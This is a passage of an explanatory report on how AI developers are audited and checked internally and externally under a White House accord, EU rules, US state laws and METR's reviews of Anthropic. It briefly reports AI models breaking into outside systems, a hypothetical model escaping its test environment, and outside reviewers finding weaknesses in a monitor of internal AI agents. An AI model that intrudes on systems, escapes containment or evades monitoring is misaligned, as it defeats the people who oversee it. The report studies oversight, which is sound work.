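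The internal team is harder to classify. It checks whether the controls work, as internal auditors do, and it presumably supplies the internal audit reports that go to the committee. But it also has to make sure the company fixes any problems. If the team redesigns the alert software after a poor result, it will be checking its own work the next time. The IIA tries to prevent this by keeping internal auditors out of management decisions. The accord has no such rule, and it does not require the board to appoint the team's head or protect that person from dismissal by managers.

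A company could solve this by splitting the team into safety specialists who help with repairs and auditors who only test and report. It could also put everyone under the executive who runs model development and still claim to have followed the accord.

The accord is just as flexible about the depth of the external audit. Either a few weeks of black-box tests and interviews (roughly AAL-1) or several years of access to everything the company does could satisfy it. The choice between an "auditor" and an "evaluator" adds to the uncertainty, since many self-described evaluators test models but do not examine how a company is run.

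The external assessment also covers only controls, monitoring and detection. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. An auditor who tested only the alert software would have had no reason to look for those warnings. Auditors who examined OpenAI's governance, read the executives' messages and interviewed the staff who had complained might have found them.

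### The December deadlines

The accord initially set no dates. The administration's AI task force, known as the Super Intelligence Force, took on the follow-up. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in mid-October that the task force had formally adopted its charter.

On 3 December, the White House published deadlines that the task force had agreed with the companies. SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, appears in xAI's place. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the commitments:

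| What each company agreed to do | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Make public a plan, with dates, for its technical safeguards | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those safeguards | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to review whether it is keeping its commitments | End of January 2027 |

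A company must hire its auditor a month before it has to have minimum standards for its controls, even though the auditor needs those standards as criteria. The auditor could use the extra month to learn how the company works, but it might also advise on the standards and then judge the company against them. Each company will have its own standards, so a good report on one may not mean the same as a good report on another. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which would help if those standards are demanding.

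The wording about the internal team also changed. In September, the team was supposed to check that the monitoring worked, but by December its job was to "monitor model safety", which sounds more like running the controls than checking them. A company could meet the deadline by forming a monitoring team without assigning any employee to find out what that team misses.

Stan points out that the schedule sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies have promised only to aim for 31 December, and an auditor hired then would have at most a month before the board committee meets. Directors are therefore more likely to see an audit plan than audit findings at the first meeting.

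### Should the first step be voluntary?

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no way to enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". The accord would give nobody the power to fine a signatory or halt a model if the signatory hired no auditor or ignored its auditor's findings.

A public promise may still have some legal force in the United States, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. A developer that advertised an independent audit it never had could face such action. But the administration has shown little interest in this kind of enforcement. Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would catch harmful uses of AI, and Duball considers it notable that he did not name the commission.

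Professional auditors such as Desai complain that the accord does not define a qualified auditor. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, argues that auditors need rules to protect the public and to stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Suppose a thorough audit costs $1 million and a superficial one costs $100,000. Both would satisfy the accord, and a customer who sees only that the company "has an external auditor" can't tell which it bought, so a developer gets little credit for spending the extra $900,000. Audit firms would gain from rules that favour established auditors, but they describe a real incentive to choose the cheaper audit.

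Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, a preference that forms part of the administration's case. Trump also argued that frontier models are so complex that outsiders have difficulty examining them, and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Complexity does make a good audit harder, but it is a weak reason to rely on the companies because it also makes it harder for anyone else to notice when a company has policed itself badly. The accord itself requires an outside assessment, so its signatories must think that outsiders can learn something useful.

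Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a more modest argument, calling the accord a start. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. The signatories also acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law over time. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, seemed more satisfied with the accord as it stands and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

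The best argument for starting with voluntary audits is speed. The companies agreed to hire auditors about three months after signing, while Illinois passed its audit law in July 2026 and will not require the first audits until 2028. Congress may take longer. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete and that consensus had been hard to reach. A voluntary audit in 2027 could also show lawmakers which kinds of access are practical and what the work costs.

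That argument depends on the companies publishing enough for anybody to learn from the audits, but the accord does not require them to. The accord could also make a law less likely if legislators conclude that the companies have already dealt with the problem. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) sees self-regulation as a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves questions about frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejects the approach and argues, in remarks that Duball quotes, that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm.

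### Self-assessment under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires a conformity assessment before a company puts a high-risk AI system on the market. For most of these systems, the company does the assessment itself.

The Act has two groups of high-risk systems. The first is systems for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. The second is AI in products that already need outside assessment under EU safety law, including many medical devices. The lender's system and the recruitment tool in the earlier examples would normally belong to the first group, and their providers could assess them without an outside assessor.

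If the lender built its own system, it would check that its quality management meets the Act's requirements. It would check its technical documents to see whether the system meets the rules on matters such as data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. It would also confirm that its design process and monitoring plan match those documents. The lender would then sign a declaration of conformity, apply the CE mark (the EU's sign that a product meets its rules) and register the system in a public database.

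Suppose that during this process the lender's tester finds the 9% error rate for borrowers under 25. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and requires that the data be examined for bias, but it sets no maximum error rate for credit scoring. The lender has to decide whether 9% is acceptable and keep documents supporting its conclusion. No outsider has to approve that conclusion before the system goes into use.

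The Act's recitals, which explain the reasons for its rules, justify self-assessment on practical grounds. Existing certifiers have more experience with product safety than with the risks of AI in areas such as hiring and credit, so lawmakers limited outside assessment, at least for an initial period. This is plausible, given the shortage of AI auditors. But it also means there are no outside checks before release in some areas where the people affected are least able to detect a fault, such as lending, where a rejected borrower sees only one decision and cannot calculate an error rate from it.

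Public authorities can later demand the lender's documents and, under certain conditions, its source code. They can also order the lender to correct the system or withdraw it. Breaking the rules for high-risk systems can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The threat of enforcement gives the lender a reason to assess its system honestly, but how strong a reason depends on how often authorities check.

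### When an outside body must assess the system

Some high-risk systems must have their conformity assessed by a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has approved for this work. For certain biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, the provider must use a notified body unless recognised technical standards or specifications exist and the provider applies them fully. AI in regulated products goes through the procedure for the product, so if a medical device already needed a notified body, that body would examine the AI requirements at the same time.

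For a biometric system, the notified body examines the provider's quality management and technical documents. It can have full access to the training and test data, and can run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It can ask for white-box access, meaning access to the trained model and its parameters, only after it has exhausted every other reasonable way of checking compliance.

Unlike most external auditors of AI, a notified body can bar a system from the market by refusing it a certificate. It can also suspend or withdraw a certificate later. A face recognition provider therefore cannot lawfully launch despite an unfavourable report, whereas a signatory to the White House accord could.

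The provider still chooses and pays the notified body. To protect the body's judgement, the Act forbids it to help design or market the systems it assesses, or to sell consultancy that would compromise its independence. A provider can look for a more lenient body, but it must declare that it has not applied to another at the same time, and notified bodies must tell one another about the certificates they refuse. These rules make it harder to collect several assessments and use only the best one.

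Certificates expire after at most four years for the listed uses and five for AI in regulated products. A substantial modification to the system requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. This avoids requiring a new certificate every time a system updates itself, but it makes the quality of the original plan very important.

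The Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Work on the technical standards fell behind, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The lender would therefore not have to complete the conformity assessment until December 2027, but it is already subject to anti-discrimination and data protection law.

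### External evaluation of general-purpose models in the EU

The EU AI Act has separate rules for companies that build general-purpose models, and these rules have applied since August 2025. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

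Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but providers must meet the Act's requirements whether or not they sign. In 2025, Meta declined to sign, so it has to show the Commission in some other way that it complies. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies have since promised in Washington to use an external auditor.

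Under the code's safety chapter, a company must normally have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model with systemic risk, in addition to running its own tests. The company can skip the external evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early enough and still couldn't find a qualified evaluator, for instance after a public call lasting 20 working days. In the second case, it must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

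Both exceptions are understandable. Repeating every test for a minor update would waste the time of scarce evaluators, and a company should not have to wait indefinitely when no evaluator is available. But the first exception relies on the company to judge how similar two models are. If the company has overlooked a new ability, it may wrongly skip the outside test that might have revealed it.

The code's internal layers are closer to the three lines model than the accord's. Under the code, companies should assign responsibility for managing risks to one set of people, for supporting and monitoring that work to another, and for assurance to someone such as the head of internal audit. That person reports to the board in its supervisory role or to another independent body. This separates the people who fix controls from those who check them, a choice the accord leaves to each company.

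The provider sends a report on the model to the Commission's AI Office, together with any available reports from the external evaluators. The provider has to judge the risk against its own criteria and should not release the model if the risk is unacceptable by those criteria, so an unfavourable evaluation does not automatically stop a release. The Commission can run its own evaluation or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

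Suppose an external evaluator finds that a model can write working attack code for a common type of server, while the developer's tests found that the model gave only minor help with such attacks. The developer may release the model anyway because it thinks its filters are strong enough. Under the accord, the board committee would be the last body to review that decision. Under the code, officials outside the company also receive the developer's reasons and the evaluator's report, and can order their own tests if the reasons seem weak.

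### Published frameworks in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose how far they involved outside evaluators. They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

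The law does not require an audit. A developer must explain how it uses outsiders to assess risks, but one that uses them very little can say so and still comply. An earlier draft would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

SB 53 makes some voluntary promises enforceable. If a developer promises in its framework that outside biologists will test every new model, and then releases one without the test, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A competitor that made no such promise could release an untested model without breaking its framework. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their promises, but also to make fewer of them. The penalty is small for businesses of this size, and no more than the estimated cost of one AAL-2 audit.

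New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes a similar approach. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks, but it does not require an independent audit. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for large developers, The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

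The two laws differ most clearly in their deadlines for reporting a critical safety incident, which are 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California shortens its deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Incident reports show officials what has gone wrong in practice, which a framework cannot do. But a company can report only what it notices, and the definition of an incident leaves out some near misses. In California, for example, a loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. A company might not have to report a model that escaped from a test environment and harmed nobody, although the escape could reveal the same weak control as a harmful incident.

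Information can also get out through employees. SB 53 protects certain staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. These provisions would help an engineer who knows that the company has ignored its framework, but they help an outside auditor less, because the law gives the auditor no right to interview that engineer.

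### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, goes further. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

The delay helps auditors because developers will have had a year under the law, which should leave a record to examine as well as a written policy. Auditors can then compare a company's plans with what staff did when a model failed a test or a release fell behind schedule, whereas on the first day they could judge only whether the plans looked sensible. Under the White House accord, the order is reversed, and companies hire their auditors before they need to have their minimum standards.

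The delay also means that none of the three states will require an audit in 2027. Once the audits begin, a yearly audit will still come too late for some releases, so it is better suited to finding lasting weaknesses, such as a safety team that managers regularly overrule.

The same large developers fall under all three state laws, and most of them have signed the accord. A company could try to use one audit to satisfy both the Illinois law and the accord, which would save money and engineers' time. It would have to make sure the audit covers everything the Illinois law requires, because an audit that satisfies the accord might examine only technical controls. Duball notes that Congress has already tried to override state AI laws, and a successful attempt could remove the Illinois audit requirement and leave the voluntary audit in place.

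Of these instruments, only the EU's procedure with a notified body lets an outside assessor block a product directly. Elsewhere, either someone else has to act on the assessor's findings or no outside assessor is required.

| Instrument | Internal check | External check | Who receives the report | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (voluntary) | A team checks the company's controls | An independent auditor or evaluator | A committee of the company's board | The committee must see that the company fixes the problem; no legal penalty |
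| EU AI Act, most high-risk systems | The provider assesses its own system | None before release; authorities can inspect later | The provider keeps the documents and gives them to authorities on request | The provider must correct the fault; authorities can order withdrawal and impose fines |
| EU AI Act, systems that need a notified body | The provider runs a quality management system and prepares the documents | A notified body | The provider receives the decision; authorities learn of refusals and withdrawals | The notified body can refuse, suspend or withdraw the certificate |
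| EU code of practice (voluntary, backed by the Act) | The company tests its models and assigns someone to provide assurance | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions | The AI Office | The company reconsiders the risk; the Commission can restrict or recall the model and impose fines |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer applies its own safety framework | An annual independent audit from 2028 | The developer, as the audited company | The developer has to respond, and the state can enforce the law; the audit is yearly and not tied to each release |
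| California SB 53 | The developer assesses risks under its published framework | No audit required | The public sees the framework and model reports; the state receives incident reports | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer applies its published framework | No audit required | The public sees the framework; the state receives incident reports | The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation |

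## Do internal and external checks work together in practice?

The White House accord and the Illinois law both add an outside auditor to a company's own checks. How much this helps depends on how many faults the auditor finds that the company's staff missed. An auditor who catches 7 in 10 faults overall may catch a much smaller share of the ones the staff missed, because both checks can fail for the same reason.

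### How both checks can miss the same fault

The chance that a fault gets past both checks is the internal staff's miss rate multiplied by the auditor's miss rate for faults the staff missed. As an invented example, suppose that a developer's systems have 1,000 faults and the staff miss 20% of them, or 200. If the auditor misses 30% of those 200, the same rate as for any other faults, then 60 faults get past both checks, or 6% of the total.

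But suppose that in 60% of the 200 cases, the auditor relies on the same flawed evidence that misled the staff, such as a log that omits some of what a model did. The auditor cannot find those 120 faults. For the other 80, the auditor has good evidence and misses 30%, or 24. In total, the auditor misses 144 of the 200, or 72%, and 14.4% of all the faults get past both checks. The audit still helps, since the staff alone would have missed 20%, but it catches only 56 of the faults they missed instead of 140.

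The developer could try to improve this result by hiring a more skilled auditor or by giving the same auditor more evidence not prepared by the developer's own staff.

| Situation | Auditor's miss rate for faults the staff missed | Share of all faults that get past both |
|---|---|---|
| The checks are independent | 30% | 6% |
| Auditor relies on the same flawed evidence in 60% of cases | 72% | 14.4% |
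| As above, but a more skilled auditor misses only 10% of the rest | 64% | 12.8% |
| Original auditor, but the same flawed evidence in only 20% of cases | 44% | 8.8% |

With these numbers, separate evidence helps much more than extra skill. The developer might even do better than 6% if its staff told the auditor which parts of the system they had not tested. The auditor could focus on those parts and might miss fewer than 30% of the remaining faults.

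An audit can also change how carefully the staff work. If they prepare for the auditor's visit and miss only 10% of faults, the total in the second row falls to 7.2%. If they relax, as critics of the three lines model fear, and miss 30%, it rises to 21.6%, which is worse than having no auditor.

Two auditors with separate evidence could both miss a fault because it is hard to find. Engineers have measured similar shared failures in software. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of the same program, then ran every version on a million test cases. Most versions rarely failed, but two or more failed on the same case much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Some cases were harder than others.

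In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai (2025) compare seven techniques for making AI safe with seven ways such techniques could fail. They point out that combining techniques adds no protection if they all fail under the same conditions. Their analysis is conceptual, so it gives no failure rates, and it covers technical methods rather than auditors.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

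Local Law 144 has applied in New York City since July 2023, long enough for researchers and officials to study the results. An employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. In principle, the employer could notice that a tool is biased, the auditor could measure the bias, a rejected applicant could complain, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection could investigate.

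Few employers published an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look up 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers, less than 5%, and the required notices from 13. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a similar number, 19 audits published in the law's first six months.

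Most of the 391 employers were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer with no published audit might not use an automated tool, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover the one it uses. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* notes that employers have complete discretion over that decision. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" because outsiders can't distinguish these cases from a violation.

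For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people with experience of audits under Local Law 144. They concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Lobbying had narrowed the definition of a hiring tool so much that most companies considered theirs exempt. Auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and software vendors, and people disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The law also relies on publicity, so an employer could publish a result showing that its tool selects one ethnic group at 40% of the rate of another and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although anti-discrimination law might forbid it.

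The interviews explain why the law produced so few audits, but 16 people are too few to show how common each problem is. Interviewees may also blame whoever makes their own job difficult. Still, their complaint about data is consistent with the city's rules, which leave auditors to determine how to access it. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the rules also leave auditors to decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

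Even a completed audit can share a weakness with the employer's own checks. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who work for Eticas.ai, a vendor of software for these audits, list unreliable data and the limited range of demographic groups among the problems they found in published audits. For example, the required comparison covers sex and ethnicity but not age. If an employer designs its internal tests around the same comparison, a tool that rejects older applicants could pass both the tests and the audit.

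In December 2025, State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the city department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the department had found one case of possible non-compliance among 32 companies, and the Comptroller's staff found 17 among the same companies. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints.

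The department had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's announcement (reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). This is a joint failure like the one in the calculation. An employer that says nothing about its tool may never hire an auditor. Its applicants don't know that software screened them, so they have no reason to complain, and officials who check its website for violations find no tool to ask about. All three outside checks depend on the same decision by the employer to disclose.

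The Comptroller's review is a better example of an external check, because its staff re-examined the same companies rather than just accepting the department's conclusions. It produced 13 recommendations. But the 17 cases are only potential violations, and a breach of the disclosure rules doesn't prove that a tool is biased. None of these studies measured whether audited tools treat applicants more fairly than other tools, or whether employers changed a tool after a bad result. They show that an audit law can fail before any audit takes place, but they provide little evidence of how well auditors perform once they have access.

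### A small trial of third-party assurance

New York's auditors mostly calculate selection rates. In January 2026, Kim and colleagues published a prototype assurance method that also examines how people inside an organisation built and run a system, so it might catch faults that selection rates don't show.

The assessor first identifies the system's leaders, designers, developers, deployers and users, and the people it affects. Interviews cover each stage of the system's life, from deciding whether AI is worth using to monitoring it after release. The assessor also collects data, code and documents. The assessor then uses a chart of good practices, called a maturity matrix, to rate each part of the work from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate ratings for the process and the outcome. A team might score well on process for consulting the staff who will use a tool, but badly on outcome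 because the tool still doesn't fit their work.

The assessor gives the whole system one of four grades, one of which means that the assessor had too little access to do the evaluation. This grade is useful because a company that withholds its records still gets a visible result. In New York, by contrast, an employer that withholds its data from an auditor may have no published audit, like hundreds of other employers.

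Two members of the research team tried the method on real systems. For the document-tagging tool, they interviewed four employees who had led, designed, built or deployed it. For the housing tool, they interviewed seven people, including three users. They also gave six experts a 10-minute presentation and asked whether the method had gaps and whether it seemed usable and effective. Kim and colleagues found early evidence that the method is sound, works in different organisations and can identify problems specific to a system. The trials also showed that assessors need to be flexible and that the timing of an assessment matters.

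The researchers acknowledge that this is a modest test. They used interviews about the document tool to design the maturity matrix and then applied the matrix to the same tool, so only the housing tool was a new case. The company had already shut down the document tool, and the housing tool was still in testing, so neither trial could show whether the method's recommendations improved a system in use.

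The method calls for interviews with the people a system affects, but the trials included no such interviews, so no housing applicant could contradict the agency's staff. Five of the six experts had worked for large financial or car companies, and the team found experts through its own contacts and their referrals. The experts judged the method from a short description and did not try it themselves.

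Kim and colleagues say that a proper test of effectiveness would follow organisations over time, assign the method to some of them at random, and measure whether their systems improved. They don't claim to have shown that a good development process causes good outcomes. Their trials still go further than most. They cite research that found about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI come with no evidence that they are usable or effective.

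A different experiment could measure how much internal and external checks overlap. Researchers could plant 100 faults in a copy of a system and let the company's staff and an outside auditor search for them separately. If the staff missed 20 and the auditor missed 14 of those 20, the auditor's miss rate for these faults would be 70%, even if it was much lower for the other 80. With only 20 faults, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones, because somebody has already thought of them.

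### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes its own assessments of the risk from its models, and METR, an outside organization, reviews some of them. METR has twice disagreed with Anthropic about automated research, the use of AI to do the work of AI researchers.

The first disagreement concerned Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In its May review, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, how it framed its questions, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The argument also overlooked that research could speed up substantially before AI had fully automated it.

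The second concerned the August report, which covered February to July. *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (Benzinga, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly said AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was less certain in the private version that METR read. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible, although it thought the estimate more likely to be too high than too low. Using Anthropic's figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

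METR thus concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The figure of 1.97 also shows a limit of the joint-failure calculation. METR used the same evidence as Anthropic but still found a problem, because the problem was in how Anthropic described its figures to the public. Using the same evidence guarantees that both checks miss a problem only when the evidence itself is wrong. If Anthropic had measured its progress incorrectly, METR could have repeated the error in its own calculation.

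The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the increase is plausibly due to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

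METR's report may have influenced that decision, but the timing doesn't prove it. Cotra notes that the company had told investors earlier that week that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. The staff who prepared the filing could have reached the same conclusion from their own data.

#### What METR saw and what it could publish

The November findings are based on unusually deep access to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. They also reviewed figures on training, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected.

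Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Part of the evidence for the acceleration is a score combining many benchmarks, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, but other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The result is therefore consistent with a small change or a very large one, and nobody knows the true rate well enough to say whether METR or Anthropic judged it better.

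Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". It said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. It also listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.

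Readers can check the benchmark calculation but have to trust METR on much of the rest. Cotra points out that METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing acceleration to AI are among the redactions. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, since publishing the details could encourage the acceleration that worries METR.

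Relying on an auditor's judgement is normal in assurance. Investors don't read a financial auditor's working papers, but the PCAOB can inspect them. METR's redacted evidence has no comparable inspector. Brundage and colleagues propose giving boards and executives, and in some cases regulators, unredacted audit reports even when the public gets a shorter version. These recipients could then check the auditor's reasoning without the company's secrets being published.

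Others might also be able to obtain the evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena it from Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors, had the authority to request an outside review of the August report but had not used it. A request from the trust would make the review less dependent on managers' goodwill, although the reviewer would still need the company's data.

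Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also influenced the scope by dropping a planned check of how much of its computing power went to safety and how much to making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion, so the cancellation does not show that the company was hiding a bad result. But readers cannot verify whether Anthropic's use of computing power matches its stated concern for safety. METR also warned that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

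METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyze data. If those models handle some kinds of evidence badly, METR and Anthropic could make the same mistake. METR also disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

#### Lighter reviews and gaps in coverage

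METR had much less access when it reviewed another part of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based entirely on the company's internal version of the report, and the reviewers called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

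Such a review can find a weak argument, as METR did in May, but it can't easily reveal that the company measured something wrongly or left it out. The two reviews of the August report examined different subjects, so comparing them can't show whether deeper access finds more problems. The lighter review had no redactions, but that doesn't show that Anthropic was more open, because a review with little confidential evidence gives the company less to remove.

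Another weakness in Anthropic's safeguards fell outside METR's two reviews, which covered misalignment and automated research. The company disclosed in August that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in one of its classifiers, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The gap made Anthropic less confident about its protection against chemical and biological misuse. An auditor misses any fault outside its scope, however deep its access elsewhere.

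External reviewers who test a particular control can find weaknesses that insiders overlooked. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organisation, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Bot Mutiny reports that they found several, and that OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected systems in use. METR has not verified the fixes, so the exercise is better evidence that outsiders can find faults than that a company corrects them.

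In all these cases, the developer chose to give METR access. A company with more to hide could refuse, leaving an evaluator with little to publish about it. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants evaluators' understanding of its systems to be as close as possible to its own. If this succeeds, METR may catch more mistakes at Anthropic, but its record there would be little evidence of how well outside evaluators work at a company that resists them.

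### Do audits reward being auditable?

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that as auditing spread through British institutions, auditors could rarely examine the work itself in much depth. They instead examined the systems that were supposed to control it, and organisations responded by building systems that were easy to audit.

Developers can respond to an external audit in two ways. A few specialists may produce documents for the auditor while everyone else works as before, or people may do more of what an auditor can check and less of what is useful. Suppose a developer's safety team wrote long, untidy reviews last year and delayed 3 of 20 releases. This year, the team completes a standard form for every release and delays none. An auditor who checks for signed forms will find a perfect record, but the team may have stopped looking for problems that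 don't fit on the form.

If Power is right, internal and external checks may become less independent over time. As a company learns what its auditors ask for, its staff prepare a larger share of the evidence those auditors see. In the earlier calculation, the share of cases in which both sides rely on the same flawed evidence would rise above 60%.

Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu (2022) make a similar criticism of AI audits in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*. They worry that a superficial audit can make a harmful system look acceptable, much as greenwashing makes a polluting company look clean. To prevent this, they want rules that specify who conducts an audit, what it covers, and why and how it is done. HireVue's narrow audit of its hiring software illustrates their concern.

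In *AI Auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) reviewed audits by academics and by others such as journalists and regulators, and found that only some led to real accountability. One reason, according to Kim and colleagues' summary of their argument, is that auditors focus too much on a model's outputs and so fail to understand the organisation around it.

Power and Birhane's team seem to want opposite changes from auditors. Power thinks they spend too much time on control systems and too little on the work, while Birhane and colleagues think AI auditors look too little at the organisation. An auditor who responded to only one of these criticisms would make the other problem worse. Kim and colleagues' method sensibly addresses both by rating process and outcome separately, so a company with excellent documents and a bad system would get different scores for the two. But an assessor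 may find it easier to confirm that a meeting took place than to measure its effect, so the process scores could receive more attention.

Brundage and colleagues also worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". They want auditors to choose their own measures instead of just confirming the company's, and to prevent companies from tailoring their behaviour to the audit criteria. They ask AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent analysis of audit quality. These steps would make it harder to prepare evidence for a known test, though an auditor who changes the measures every year would struggle to show whether a company has improved.

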